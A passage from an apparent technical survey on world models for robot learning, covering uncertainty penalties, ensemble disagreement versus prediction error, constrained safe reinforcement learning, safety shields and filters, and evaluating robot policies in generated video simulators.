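MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, uses a cut-off instead. It compares the predictions of every pair of networks in the ensemble:

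if the largest disagreement > threshold: next state = HALT, with reward −κ

An imagined rollout that enters the halt state can't leave it, and the penalty κ is large enough to make ending up there unattractive. If disagreement about the wet corridor exceeds the threshold, the robot avoids the corridor, however quick the delivery looks. The uncertainty estimate only has to separate familiar situations from unfamiliar ones, so its exact size doesn't matter. But the designer still has to choose the threshold, and a slight change in disagreement can turn an acceptable plan into a forbidden one.

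### Staying near recorded behaviour

Dreamer 4 learns from fixed recordings too, but its penalty doesn't require an ensemble. Before practice in imagination begins, Hafner and colleagues save a frozen copy of the policy that imitates human players. They then add a term to the training objective that grows as the new policy moves away from that copy:

penalty = 0.3 × sum over actions of π(action) × ln[π(action) / π₀(action)]

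Here π is the new policy and π₀ is the frozen copy. Suppose in some situation the copy digs 90% of the time and jumps 10%. Before multiplying by 0.3, the penalty is ln(1/0.9), about 0.1, for a policy that always digs and ln(1/0.1), about 2.3, for one that always jumps. The penalty for always taking an action grows without limit as the copy's probability of taking that action approaches zero.

This takes much less compute than training several copies of a two-billion-parameter model. But the penalty measures how unusual an action is, not how badly the model predicts its result, so it discourages a rare action even if the model predicts the outcome perfectly. It could also miss a harmful sequence of ordinary actions, like the ones that ruined plans in Tian and colleagues' cube-moving task.

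### Replanning after each observation

An agent that plans at decision time, as PETS does, is further protected by replanning after every action. This works well against gradual drift but poorly against a first action that can't be undone. For example, a robot that falls as soon as it enters the wet corridor can't use its next observation to prevent the fall.

### Does disagreement reveal the error?

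For a reward penalty to work, disagreement must be the right size, and for a halt state it must at least be higher where the model is less accurate. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested both properties in a released world model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The model comes from RWM-U, a method that subtracts the disagreement among five networks from the reward, much as MOPO does. Singh compared the model's predictions with ten recorded 20-second episodes.

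Disagreement tended to be larger where the errors were larger. Over 100-step rollouts, its rank correlation with the error was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. But it was far too small to indicate the size of the errors. Only 4.6% of the true values lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the roughly 68% expected if the spread were correct.

The shortfall grows with rollout length, so raising λ to any single value can't correct it at every length. The spread needed multiplying by 6.6 for predictions one step ahead, by 31 for 100-step rollouts and by 42 for 368-step rollouts.

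Singh identifies two design choices that contribute to the problem. The five networks share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The software also feeds their average prediction back to all of them at every step, which stops their differences from building up. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%.

Adjusting the spread separately for each rollout length brought coverage close to 68%, but large errors remained more common than the adjusted spread implied. Singh studied only one robot with one gait and trained no policy, so the effect of these faults on behaviour is unknown.

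World models that predict latent states can have a more serious problem. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained Dreamer-type models five times on each of four simulated control tasks. They added an ensemble to measure disagreement, then ran 50-step rollouts from the most and least familiar states. They measured the real error by carrying out the same actions in the simulator and comparing the body positions.

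In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement between the networks in the ensemble started high but soon fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar states, even as the error in the predicted body positions grew. The researchers attribute this to the model pulling its rollouts back towards situations that are common in the training data, whether or not the real system would return to them. For example, a model of a skidding car might predict that the car is soon back in its lane, and the networks would all agree because each was trained on plenty of data about driving in a lane.

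The models also consistently overestimated rewards, probably because the common situations were those of a skilled agent. A penalty based on disagreement would do little to correct this. The evidence for the pull is mostly visual, but measurements do show the gap between error and disagreement. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone won't solve the problem, and that the latent dynamics may have to change.

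In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) found that how well disagreement among predictors indicates their error depends on the actions being considered. In tests with a simulated running figure, the disagreement among five predictors had a rank correlation of 0.68 with their error when the actions came from a policy trained for the task. With random actions, the correlation was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

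Adding a measure of distance from the training data improved the ranking for these predictors, but the same formula made it slightly worse for two other types of world model, in which disagreement alone had correlations of 0.78 and 0.42. The correction therefore needs to be tested separately for each type of model. The study did not examine whether disagreement predicts low rewards or failed tasks.

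*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) proposes learning the uncertainty as part of the latent state. Each predicted state includes a "doubt", which accumulates over the rollout and reduces the rollout's influence on learning and decisions. In tests on four types of world model, this signal detected changed environments and drifting rollouts that 17 existing measures largely missed. The paper also reports safer choices and faster learning, which are closer to what a user needs than a correlation between uncertainty and prediction error.

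### Detecting hallucinations in generated video

Video models sometimes generate physically impossible objects or movements, which researchers call hallucinations. Running several copies of a model with billions of parameters to look for disagreement would take a great deal of computation. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduce C3, a method that instead attaches a small network to a single video model. For every small part of each frame, the network estimates the probability q that the prediction is accurate to within a set tolerance.

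During training, the researchers compare the generated video with a real recording of the same actions. For each part of the video, the network estimates the probability q that the part is accurate. The researchers set y to 1 if it is accurate and 0 if it isn't, and the network's loss is (q − y)². If a kind of prediction is accurate 70% of the time, the expected loss is (q − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is lowest when q is 0.7. Both overconfidence and excessive caution therefore increase the expected loss. The method displays the probabilities as a heat map, with uncertain areas in red.

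In one generated video, a green object appeared from nowhere in the robot's gripper and changed shape. The heat map marked that area as uncertain, along with areas hidden behind the robot's arm. On recordings held back from training, the stated probabilities closely matched how often predictions were accurate.

Confidence was more weakly linked to the size of the error. The correlation was −0.37 for a version with one fixed tolerance and −0.17 for a version with an adjustable one, where a perfect signal would score −1. A method can be well calibrated on average and still be mediocre at separating good predictions from bad ones.

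Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 trajectories on a real robot arm under unfamiliar conditions, ten for each of five changes, such as different lighting, a cluttered scene or a towel attached to the gripper. The heat maps highlighted faulty areas in the examples they show. However, calibration is theoretically guaranteed only within the training distribution. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) attributes this limitation to methods of this kind in general.

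Developers who use a commercial video generator may have no access to its internal workings. *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) presents a way to estimate a text-to-video model's uncertainty without that access. The method separates uncertainty due to randomness from uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge, but it gives only one overall estimate per video, so a planner couldn't use it to tell which part of a predicted future is wrong.

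There is little evidence that these signals predict real failure. Mei and colleagues measured errors in the video, not whether a robot dropped the object or hit something. A direct test would be to record the uncertainty before each real attempt, then check whether attempts with high uncertainty fail more often.

### Objections to these methods

Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. Suppose the recordings contain ten trips through the wet corridor, with one fall. Some resampled training sets will contain no falls and others one or two, so the networks' risk estimates might range from 0% to 20%, and that disagreement is a useful warning. But if the ten trips include no falls, none of the resampled sets will either. The networks may still differ a little because they start from different random weights, but nothing in the data will make their risk estimates differ.

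Training the networks more independently helps somewhat. When Singh trained full networks separately on the robot data, the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps improved by a factor of 1.8, although these networks also had more parameters in total. Short rollouts and behaviour penalties don't depend on disagreement, so they can add protection. But neither would reliably prevent a fall that is one step away and involves an action common in the recordings, so the objection is serious for rare accidents.

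A related complaint is that uncertainty estimates fail where they are most needed. Vakalis's result with random actions and the rollouts in *Biased Dreams* support this. One reply is to combine the methods. Rollouts that start from real states and stop early stay closer to the data, where disagreement is more informative. A halt state might also have stopped many of the rollouts that Berger and colleagues started in unfamiliar states, because disagreement was high at the beginning. It would have helped less with the rollouts that started in familiar states, where errors grew while disagreement stayed low.

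Finally, pessimism can rule out useful new behaviour. If the risk of a fall in the wet corridor really were 1%, the penalty of 5 would make the robot lose 3.9 points on every trip. The robot would also never collect the data that could correct the mistake.

During training, designers can reward uncertainty instead of penalizing it. The survey *World Models* describes Plan2Explore, an agent that seeks out states where its ensemble's predictions differ in order to learn about them. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) also uses uncertainty to guide exploration, but measures it by the variation among samples from one model. That variation may reflect randomness as well as what the model hasn't learned. Chua and colleagues warn that an agent that can't separate the two may keep returning to something unpredictable that it can't learn anything from.

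This kind of exploration makes sense only where mistakes would do little harm. In the corridor example, it would take 65 supervised trips without a fall to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below the break-even point of about 4.5%. Such trips are reasonable for a delivery robot with someone walking beside it to catch it, but not for a robotaxi that might run someone over.

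## Enforcing safety limits in imagination

An agent can crash in a world model without damaging anything, so in principle it could learn which actions are dangerous before taking them in reality. Researchers pursue this in two main ways. Some train the agent to keep predicted accidents within a set limit, while others check each action before the agent takes it and block it if the predicted outcome is dangerous. Both methods need a world model that can predict accidents, and the model needs some source of information about accidents to learn from.

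### A budget for accidents

At each step, the agent receives a safety cost as well as a reward, for example 1 if it hits something and 0 if it doesn't. The designer sets a budget, and training looks for the policy that solves a constrained problem:

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ budget

The designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each collision, but the right penalty is hard to know in advance. Constrained training adjusts the penalty as it goes along. The agent maximises reward − price × cost, and the price (technically a Lagrange multiplier) changes after each round:

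new price = max(0, old price + rate × (average cost − budget))

Suppose the warehouse cart can take a fast route, which earns 10 points but causes 0.3 collisions per delivery on average, or a slow route, which earns 6 points and causes none. The budget is 0.1 collisions per delivery. The penalty per collision starts at zero, and after each round it rises or falls by 10 times the amount the cart was over or under budget. The cart takes the fast route and exceeds the budget by 0.2, so the penalty rises by 2. After seven such rounds the penalty is 14 and the fast route is worth 10 − 14 × 0.3 = 5.8 points, so the cart switches to the slow one. It is then 0.1 under budget, so the penalty falls to 13, the fast route is worth 6.1 points, and the cart switches back. From then on it takes the fast route in one round out of three, which averages exactly 0.1 collisions per delivery.

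The cart therefore uses its whole budget. A designer who wants no collisions has to set the budget at or near zero, which is harder for the cart to meet.

### From LAMBDA to SafeDojo

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) describes LAMBDA, which applies this method to the kind of world model that Dreamer uses. LAMBDA learns one critic for reward and another for cost, both from imagined rollouts. To allow for the model's errors, it draws several versions of the model that all fit the data and runs the same policy in each. It then uses the highest reward estimate, to encourage exploration, and the highest cost estimate, which is pessimistic like an uncertainty penalty.

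As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box without hitting obstacles. The safety limit was 25 units of cost per 1,000-step episode, and LAMBDA was the only agent tested that stayed within it on all six tasks. It needed one or two million steps of experience, while the methods without a world model had 10 million, or 100 million on the hardest task. However, LAMBDA never learned to push the box to its goal. It also incurred cost at about the same rate during training as the other methods did, and the researchers leave open how an agent could stay within the limit while it is still learning.

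*SafeDreamer*, by Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), adds a cost predictor and a cost critic to DreamerV3 and lowers the cost limit from 25 to 2. One version plans at decision time with the cross-entropy method. It keeps the sampled plans with the highest reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit, or the plans with the lowest predicted cost if too few are within it. Another version trains a policy in imagination with an adjustable penalty on cost. On five tasks with camera images, this version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost.

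Huang and colleagues generally avoided setting the cost budget to zero on these tasks because the model predicts a small cost even when the agent is completely safe. With a budget of zero, the planner might reject every plan.

Avoiding harm barely reduced the reward in some tasks but reduced it substantially in others. In a car-racing game where the cost counted steps with a skidding wheel, SafeDreamer had a cost of 0.04 per episode, compared with 580 for DreamerV3, and its reward was only slightly lower, at 763 compared with 775. On a simulated racetrack with barriers, the cost fell from 56.4 to 0.43, but the reward also fell by about a fifth. Neither LAMBDA nor SafeDreamer was tried on a physical robot.

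*SafeDojo* (2026) extends the approach to vision-language-action models and includes tests on hardware. The policy trains in a video world model. One network estimates from the predicted frames whether the task is succeeding, and another predicts the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The cost of a rollout is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, with a budget of 0.2.

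The researchers compared SafeDojo with other methods on 16 simulated tabletop tasks and on five real ones, with a box placed in the robot's path. Each method had ten attempts at each real task. "Safe success" means completing the task without touching the obstacle.

| Method | Success, simulated | Safe success, simulated | Success, real | Safe success, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of collision-free demonstrations | 52% | 39% | 20% | 10% |
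| AEGIS (safety filter based on geometry) | 32% | 29% | 18% | 16% |
| SafeVLA (cost budget, no world model) | 54% | 45% | 40% | 36% |
| WoVR (world model, no safety cost) | 51% | 38% | 66% | 22% |
| SafeDojo | 65% | 53% | 76% | 70% |

WoVR completed two thirds of its real attempts but hit the box in most of them, so practice in a world model doesn't make a robot act safely unless the training includes a safety cost. SafeDojo's advantage on the real arm is too large to be a likely result of chance, although ten attempts are too few to judge any single task. In simulation, SafeDojo had almost no advantage over SafeVLA (49.6% against 49.5%) when the researchers moved the obstacles to positions not used in training.

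The adjustable penalty weight didn't remove the need for tuning either. On one simulated task, safe success was 58% with a starting weight of 0.2 and 26% with a starting weight of 0.6. Training included only 20 to 100 updates, too few to correct a poor starting value.

### Vetoing actions before they happen

A policy trained with a budget may still occasionally choose a dangerous action. A shield is a separate check that overrides any action likely to break a safety rule. In the original form of shielding, engineers write the rule in formal logic and build a model of the environment by hand, and can then prove that the shielded agent obeys the rule. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) explains that a shield can also act before the agent chooses, by removing unsafe actions from its options.

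In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) replaced the hand-built model with a learned one. Their shield works in four steps:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The world model generates a number of imagined rollouts, such as 20, that begin with this action.
3. A classifier labels every predicted state as safe or unsafe.
4. If the share of rollouts with an unsafe state is above a threshold, such as 15%, the shield tries other actions until it finds an acceptable one. If it finds none, it picks an action at random.

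If four of the 20 rollouts (20%) contain a collision, the shield vetoes the action. In a grid world whose layout changed between episodes, the shield reduced violations in testing from 33.7 per episode to 4.5. The shield has no formal guarantee, because the proof requires a correct model and a learned model may be wrong. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later used DreamerV3 to look ahead in a similar way.

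A shield also has to look far enough ahead. Suppose the cart is two metres from a shelf and needs three metres to stop. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but a collision is already unavoidable. Some recent systems, called latent safety filters, address this by learning a safety value instead of checking a few steps:

safety value of an action = the lower of (present safety margin, best safety value available at the next step)

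The margin is negative if the agent is already violating the rule. Because the calculation takes the lower number at every step, one unavoidable collision makes the value negative, however safe the earlier steps are. The filter lets the policy act while the value stays above a threshold, and otherwise takes the action with the highest safety value.

Any such filter needs a safe alternative to the blocked action. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that stopping, the obvious choice, can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or bearing a load. A filter can also block too much. On one of the simulated tasks in the SafeDojo comparison, the geometric filter AEGIS avoided every collision but never completed the task.

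### Learning about danger without incurring it

A budget enforced in imagination limits only the predicted cost. If the robot in the two-corridor example had a budget of 0.05 falls per trip, it would still take the wet corridor, because its model predicts only 0.01. The true rate of 0.1 is twice what the designer allowed. The multiplier can't correct this if it responds only to imagined falls.

In SafeDojo, the average predicted cost on one task was 0.101, about half the budget, yet 28% of test episodes in the simulator included a collision. The two figures measure different things, since the cost is an average of contact probabilities. The researchers caution that meeting the budget in imagination doesn't establish that the policy meets a safety limit in use.

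To predict accidents well, a model needs examples of them. He and colleagues call visits to unsafe states during training "a necessary sacrifice" unless the model can learn about them beforehand. In their fixed grid world, the agent with the learned shield committed 1,262 violations during training, while the agent without a shield committed 2,306. A third agent, whose shield had access to the game's own program, committed none, but its world model predicted future frames less well. The researchers suggest that the model had difficulty representing unsafe states because the agent had never entered one.

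A bad early model can also keep the agent from gathering the experience needed to improve the model. If the classifier starts by labelling everything unsafe, the shield stops the agent from exploring, and the classifier never gets the data to correct its errors. He et al. therefore switched the shield on gradually, which improved the reward in training but blocked fewer of the agent's early mistakes.

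The most practical way to get data on accidents is to simulate them. For each group of four tasks, SafeDojo learned from 750 simulated attempts with collisions and 750 without. It used only 50 real demonstrations per task, all collision-free, and the resulting policy still avoided the box in most of its real attempts. This is good evidence that a robot can learn to avoid some dangers without encountering them in the real world. But bumping into a box is easy to simulate, and the method may work less well for spilled liquids or unpredictable people. Generated driving scenarios can supply other rare events, provided the generator gets their physics right.

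Developers also need examples of unsafe actions to set a filter's threshold. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses a method called conformal calibration. The filter gives each action a danger score and refuses those at or above the threshold. Suppose the developers have 99 recorded unsafe actions that they did not use for training. If they set the threshold at the fifth-lowest of those scores, the filter has at most a 5% chance of accepting a new unsafe action. A 1% limit requires at least 99 unsafe examples, and a 0.1% limit at least 999. The guarantee assumes that future hazards resemble the recorded ones. It applies to each unsafe proposal, so an agent that proposes many unsafe actions may still have an accident.

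### Hazards missing from the latent state

Even a model trained on plenty of accidents can fail if its latent state contains enough information for the task but not enough for safety. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) showed this with a real robot arm in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* The robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a latent safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax rose above 72°C. The filter succeeded in all 20 trials with an ordinary camera and an infrared one, but failed 85% of the time with only the ordinary camera.

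A standard accuracy test could have hidden the problem. A classifier that used the ordinary camera's images was right 87% of the time about whether the wax was overheating, but only 63% when safe and unsafe cases had equal weight. The researchers estimate that an ordinary image removes about 22% of the uncertainty about overheating, compared with 80% for an infrared image.

In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could detect a spill once it happened but couldn't show beforehand whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made that mistake only once.

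Kim and colleagues propose a remedy for each task. For the wax, they use infrared data in training so the model learns to represent temperature, even though the robot has only the ordinary camera when it operates. For the rice, they adjust the controller's caution to match how well the model predicts failures. Both remedies made the camera-only robot safer but more conservative.

Mootz and colleagues explain part of this excess caution. If a safe situation and a dangerous one have the same latent state, a filter has to treat them alike, so it can't block the dangerous action without also blocking the safe one. To measure this, they group recorded actions into cells, each containing similar actions taken from similar latent states. The "overlap" is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. If 300 of 1,000 safe actions are in such cells, any filter that makes one decision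 per cell must block at least 30% of the safe actions to block every recorded dangerous one.

They compared three ways to use safety labels in a simulated navigation task: training a classifier on top of an existing world model, training the world model itself to predict safety, and training a separate encoder for the filter. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. With the same guaranteed limit on accepted dangers, its filter blocked the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. This design can recover a hazard the world model's encoder discarded, but not one the sensors never detected, so it wouldn't have helped the robot that had no infrared data.

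When Huang and colleagues stopped requiring SafeDreamer's latent state to contain enough information to reconstruct the image, the agent's safety violations no longer fell during training.

### Choosing what to count as harm

Like a badly written reward, a cost signal can leave out a harm that matters, and the safety limit then doesn't stop the agent from causing it. SafeDojo's labels record only whether the robot touched an obstacle, so a light brush counts the same as a violent blow, and a near miss doesn't count at all. The car-racing cost counts skids, so a driver that left the track without skidding would incur no cost.

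*AnySafe* (2025) lets people specify the harm after training. The user supplies an image of a situation to avoid, and the filter treats any state whose latent code is similar enough to the image's as a failure. The filter trains with images from the world model's data as possible constraints. This is more flexible than one fixed rule, but an image can't easily express a limit on force or temperature. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) instead uses people's preferences and their reasons for them.

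### Zero violations in simulation

A result of zero violations shows that the agent did not break the stated rule in the episodes tested. How much it shows about future episodes depends first on how many were tested. Huang and colleagues evaluate an agent over ten episodes at a time. At 95% confidence, ten episodes without a violation are compatible with violations in up to 26% of future episodes, and 50 are compatible with violations in up to 5.8%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation. A fast simulator can run that many, so this limitation is fairly easy to fix.

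More episodes don't help if the simulator differs from reality. The shield with access to the game's program had a perfect record in training and testing in He and colleagues' grid worlds, but that depended on the absence of chance events. The researchers then tried it on a car that had to stop near the edge of a cliff. When the car's controls had a 50% chance of sticking at each step, it went over the edge about 80 times in training and 0.22 times per episode in testing.

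An agent can also avoid every violation by doing nothing. The robots in SafeDreamer's navigation tasks, for example, start in a safe place and could stay there. A violation count therefore needs to be paired with a measure of task success, as in SafeDojo's "safe success". Even good results on both may not hold with a new gripper, after a software update or in a different room. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that evidence gathered for one configuration can't be presumed valid after a material change, so developers would have to repeat at least some of the tests.

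## Testing agents inside generated worlds

Developers who have to repeat safety tests after every change to a robot soon run short of robots, staff and time, and some tests would put people in danger. A world model can serve as a test track instead. The agent under test doesn't train in the model or plan with it. It acts as it normally would, and the model generates the consequences:

1. The tester picks a starting image and a task.
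2. The agent chooses an action.
3. The world model generates what the agent's cameras would show next, and the agent chooses again.
4. When the episode ends, a person or a program decides whether the agent succeeded and whether it did any harm.

### Worlds made to order

Genie 3 can build such a track from a text prompt. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that its scenes run at 24 frames a second and stay largely consistent for several minutes. The model can refer back to what it generated up to about a minute earlier, so trees beside a building usually look the same when the user looks back at them.

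Google DeepMind tested SIMA, its general-purpose agent for 3D virtual settings, in these worlds. The researchers gave SIMA several goals in each world, and it pursued them by sending movement commands to Genie 3. Genie 3 did not receive the goals, so, like Dreamer 4's frame predictor, it could not steer its output toward fulfilling them. The announcement shows that an agent can operate in a generated world, but it gives no success rates to compare with SIMA's performance elsewhere. SIMA could do little except move around, because changes such as new weather came from text prompts.

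*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced Genie 3's successor on 27 October 2026. The new model adds sound, speech, and more realistic collisions and human movement. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. But DeepMind had already said that Genie 3 could do this for several minutes. The limit Gangwar cites may be the one on public access, since Starling Lab (2026) found that Genie 3 sessions stopped after 60 seconds.

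On its page for *Genie 4*, Google DeepMind says the model offers "a few minutes" of continuous interaction and that visual details and object permanence can drift. The drift becomes more noticeable in longer simulations, after several complex prompts, or as the user moves around the scene. A demanding test is likely to involve all three. DeepMind also lists interactions among several independent agents as an unsolved problem, which limits tests involving crowds or traffic.

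Another Gemini model can direct events in Genie 4. It breaks a complex prompt into steps, monitors the scene as it appears and adjusts the steps to keep events on course. A tester could use this to stage an accident at a chosen moment. But if the prompt described the agent succeeding, the simulator would steer events towards the outcome the test was supposed to measure.

DeepMind's robotics demonstration has a related limitation. A Gemini model writes a multi-step plan, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates the scene. A caption such as "pick up the cup" describes a result, whereas a real robot sends movement commands to its joints, which may not achieve that result. The demonstration could help show whether a plan makes sense, but not whether the robot would succeed in picking up the cup.

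In February 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which adapts Genie 3 to generate both camera images and the lidar readings (distances measured with laser light) that driving software also needs. Waymo's engineers can use it to test the software on events that its cars seldom or never meet, such as a tornado. Simulation is most useful for these events, but simulations of them are also the hardest to check, because there are few real recordings to compare them with.

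### Eight robot policies in a Veo simulator

Testing an agent in a generated world is only useful if the results match those of real trials. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team compared the two on a large scale in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team further trained Veo 2, a video generator, on robot recordings. The resulting model takes the current camera images and a sequence of robot poses, and generates the images that would follow. The robot has two arms and four cameras. The model generates all four camera views together as tiles of one picture, which helps keep them consistent.

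The researchers tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including instructions with typos or in another language. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and a person judged it a success or a failure. The researchers then ran the same combinations on real robots. The study includes more than 1,600 real trials, counting the later tests on altered scenes.

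The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately. Their simulated success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were lower. The paper links this gap to faults in the generated video, which is weakest where the robot touches small objects. In one example, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

The team used two measures of agreement. The Pearson correlation is 1 if the simulated and real success rates, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line. To calculate the second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), the team took each policy, found every other policy that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it (a value inversion), and recorded the largest real difference in success rate among those pairs. The MMRV is the average of these differences over all the policies. Suppose three policies succeed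 in 80%, 60% and 50% of real trials, and in 50%, 30% and 35% of generated ones. The simulator ranks the first policy correctly but swaps the other two, whose real success rates differ by 10 percentage points, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.07.

Correlation and MMRV can both be perfect even when the simulated success rates are badly wrong. If three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time in reality and 40%, 30% and 20% in simulation, the correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0. A developer could use this simulation to pick the best policy, but not to show that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts.

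The team also tested scenes unlike those in the training data. An image editor altered the view from the overhead camera by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. Another version of Veo then filled in the other three views. To check the predictions, the researchers rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects as closely as they could.

For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the simulator's predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones, and the MMRV was 0.06. A correlation over so few conditions would be weak evidence by itself, but the simulator also ranked the conditions correctly. It predicted that the toys would lower the success rate the least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object the most. The videos suggested that many of the failures happened because the robot went for a familiar object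 instead of the one it was told to move. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for instance, it reached for a banana.

When the researchers compared five policies in the altered scenes, the predictions also correlated strongly with the real results, especially for backgrounds and toys. With unfamiliar objects, all the policies did so badly that it was hard to tell them apart.

The safety tests looked for hazards that depend on what the robot does, rather than plainly dangerous instructions. Each scene had to contain a hazard and an ambiguity that the robot could resolve only by using both the image and the request. Gemini 2.5 Pro filtered out scenarios that didn't qualify. In one remaining scenario, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and a person's hand was in the way. The simulated robot moved towards the block and touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop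 with scissors still lying on it, which could have broken the screen.

The researchers repeated these scenarios with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. This is persuasive evidence that a generated world can reveal a real hazard before anyone gets hurt. But the paper gives only examples. It doesn't report how many predicted hazards were false alarms, or how often the simulator showed a safe outcome when the real robot would have caused harm.

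### Do other studies agree?

Several groups published similar comparisons in 2026, and most report that simulated and real results rise and fall together. *PlayWorld* tested policies with a wide range of success rates, each in 20 real trials and 50 simulated ones. *ProWorld* tested three policies on four tasks in a simulator that generates both the robot's joint positions and several camera views, because many policies rely on both. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* compared six policies, each over the same 90 sessions, and used GPT-5 to judge the generated videos. *DreamTrue* tested four policies on three two-armed tasks, but its reference was a conventional physics simulator, not a real robot.

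| Study | What the policy does in the test | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (one policy, altered scenes) | Reacts to generated images | Real robots | 0.86 |
| *PlayWorld* | Reacts to generated images | Real robots | 0.88 |
| *ProWorld* | Reacts to generated images | Real robots | 0.95 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Supplies a fixed action sequence | Real robots | 0.98 |
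| *DreamTrue* | Supplies a fixed action sequence | Physics simulator | 0.94 (ranks) |

The figures come from different robots and tasks, so they don't show which simulator is best. The simulator also had an easier problem in the two studies with fixed action sequences, because its errors couldn't affect which actions came next. When a policy reacts to generated images, a small error can lead it to choose an action it wouldn't have taken on the real robot, which makes the episode diverge further from what would really have happened.

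The studies found errors in both directions. The Veo simulator made policies look worse than they were, but *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both world models it tested made tasks easier than in reality. *PlayWorld* and *ProWorld* both warn about generated successes that would not have happened, such as an object that moves with the gripper after a failed grasp. A tester therefore can't apply one standard correction to every simulator.

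*DreamTrue* shows which policies benefit most from such errors. For an earlier type of model, the relationship between simulated and true success was roughly

simulated success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

A policy that never succeeded would therefore appear to succeed about 9% of the time, while one that succeeded 90% of the time would appear to succeed about 91% of the time. The model overestimated weak policies much more than strong ones. Further training to make the video follow the robot's actions more faithfully reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and removed most of the upward bias. *ProWorld* addresses the same problem by adding failed attempts from a physics simulator to the training data.

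Cutting computing time can also make a world model rank policies differently from their real ranking. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ran three robot policies in five world models on 17 tasks. When it cut video generation to two sampling steps, some of the models kept the real ranking, but those trained only to reconstruct images lost it.

Good agreement may not carry over to new policies either. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that agreement depends on which policies the researchers test. A simulator adjusted to suit familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the video. *Robotic Video World Models* therefore recommends these tests mainly for comparing policies during development. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that a test world should preserve the policies' risk profile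 as well as their ranking and success rates, but none of the correlations in the table measures whether the risk profile is preserved.

### From "safe in the generated world" to "safe in the real one"

Suppose the warehouse cart completes 10,000 generated trips without a collision. If the trips are independent, its collision rate in the generated world is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. To conclude that the cart is about as safe in a real warehouse, the developer needs four more premises:

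- Coverage: the generated trips include the conditions that the cart will meet.
- Fidelity: if an action would cause a collision in reality, the model shows a collision, even when such events are rare.
- Independence: the test doesn't share the cart's own mistakes.
- Consistent behaviour: the cart acts as it would in the warehouse, even if it can tell that the world is generated.

In a generated world, testers can request a hazard as often as necessary, such as a worker stepping out from behind a shelf, but only if somebody thinks of it. If a worker steps out on one real trip in 1,000 and the generator never produces one, testers learn nothing about that danger from a million clean trips. An eight-second test also can't include a fault that develops over 20 minutes, such as an overheating brake.

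Staged hazards also don't give an accident rate by themselves. For that, the developer has to combine two quantities:

accidents per trip = sum over situations of (frequency of the situation × chance that the agent fails in it)

If a worker steps out in front of the cart on one trip in 1,000 and the cart hits the worker in 20% of those cases, this hazard causes one accident per 5,000 trips. Tests in the generated world can at best estimate the 20%. How often workers step out has to be measured by observing real warehouses.

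The 20% in turn depends on how closely the model matches reality. If the model shows the cart stopping in time in three quarters of the cases that would really end in a collision, the test gives a failure rate of 5% and an estimate of one accident in 20,000 trips. An average error of 7 percentage points, as in *DreamTrue*, is small enough to distinguish a policy that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time, but far too large to tell whether accidents happen once in 100 trips or once in 10,000. One way to reduce this problem is to have the world model generate only what the sensors detect and leave the traffic and physics to a conventional simulator, as a driving system called OmniDreams does.

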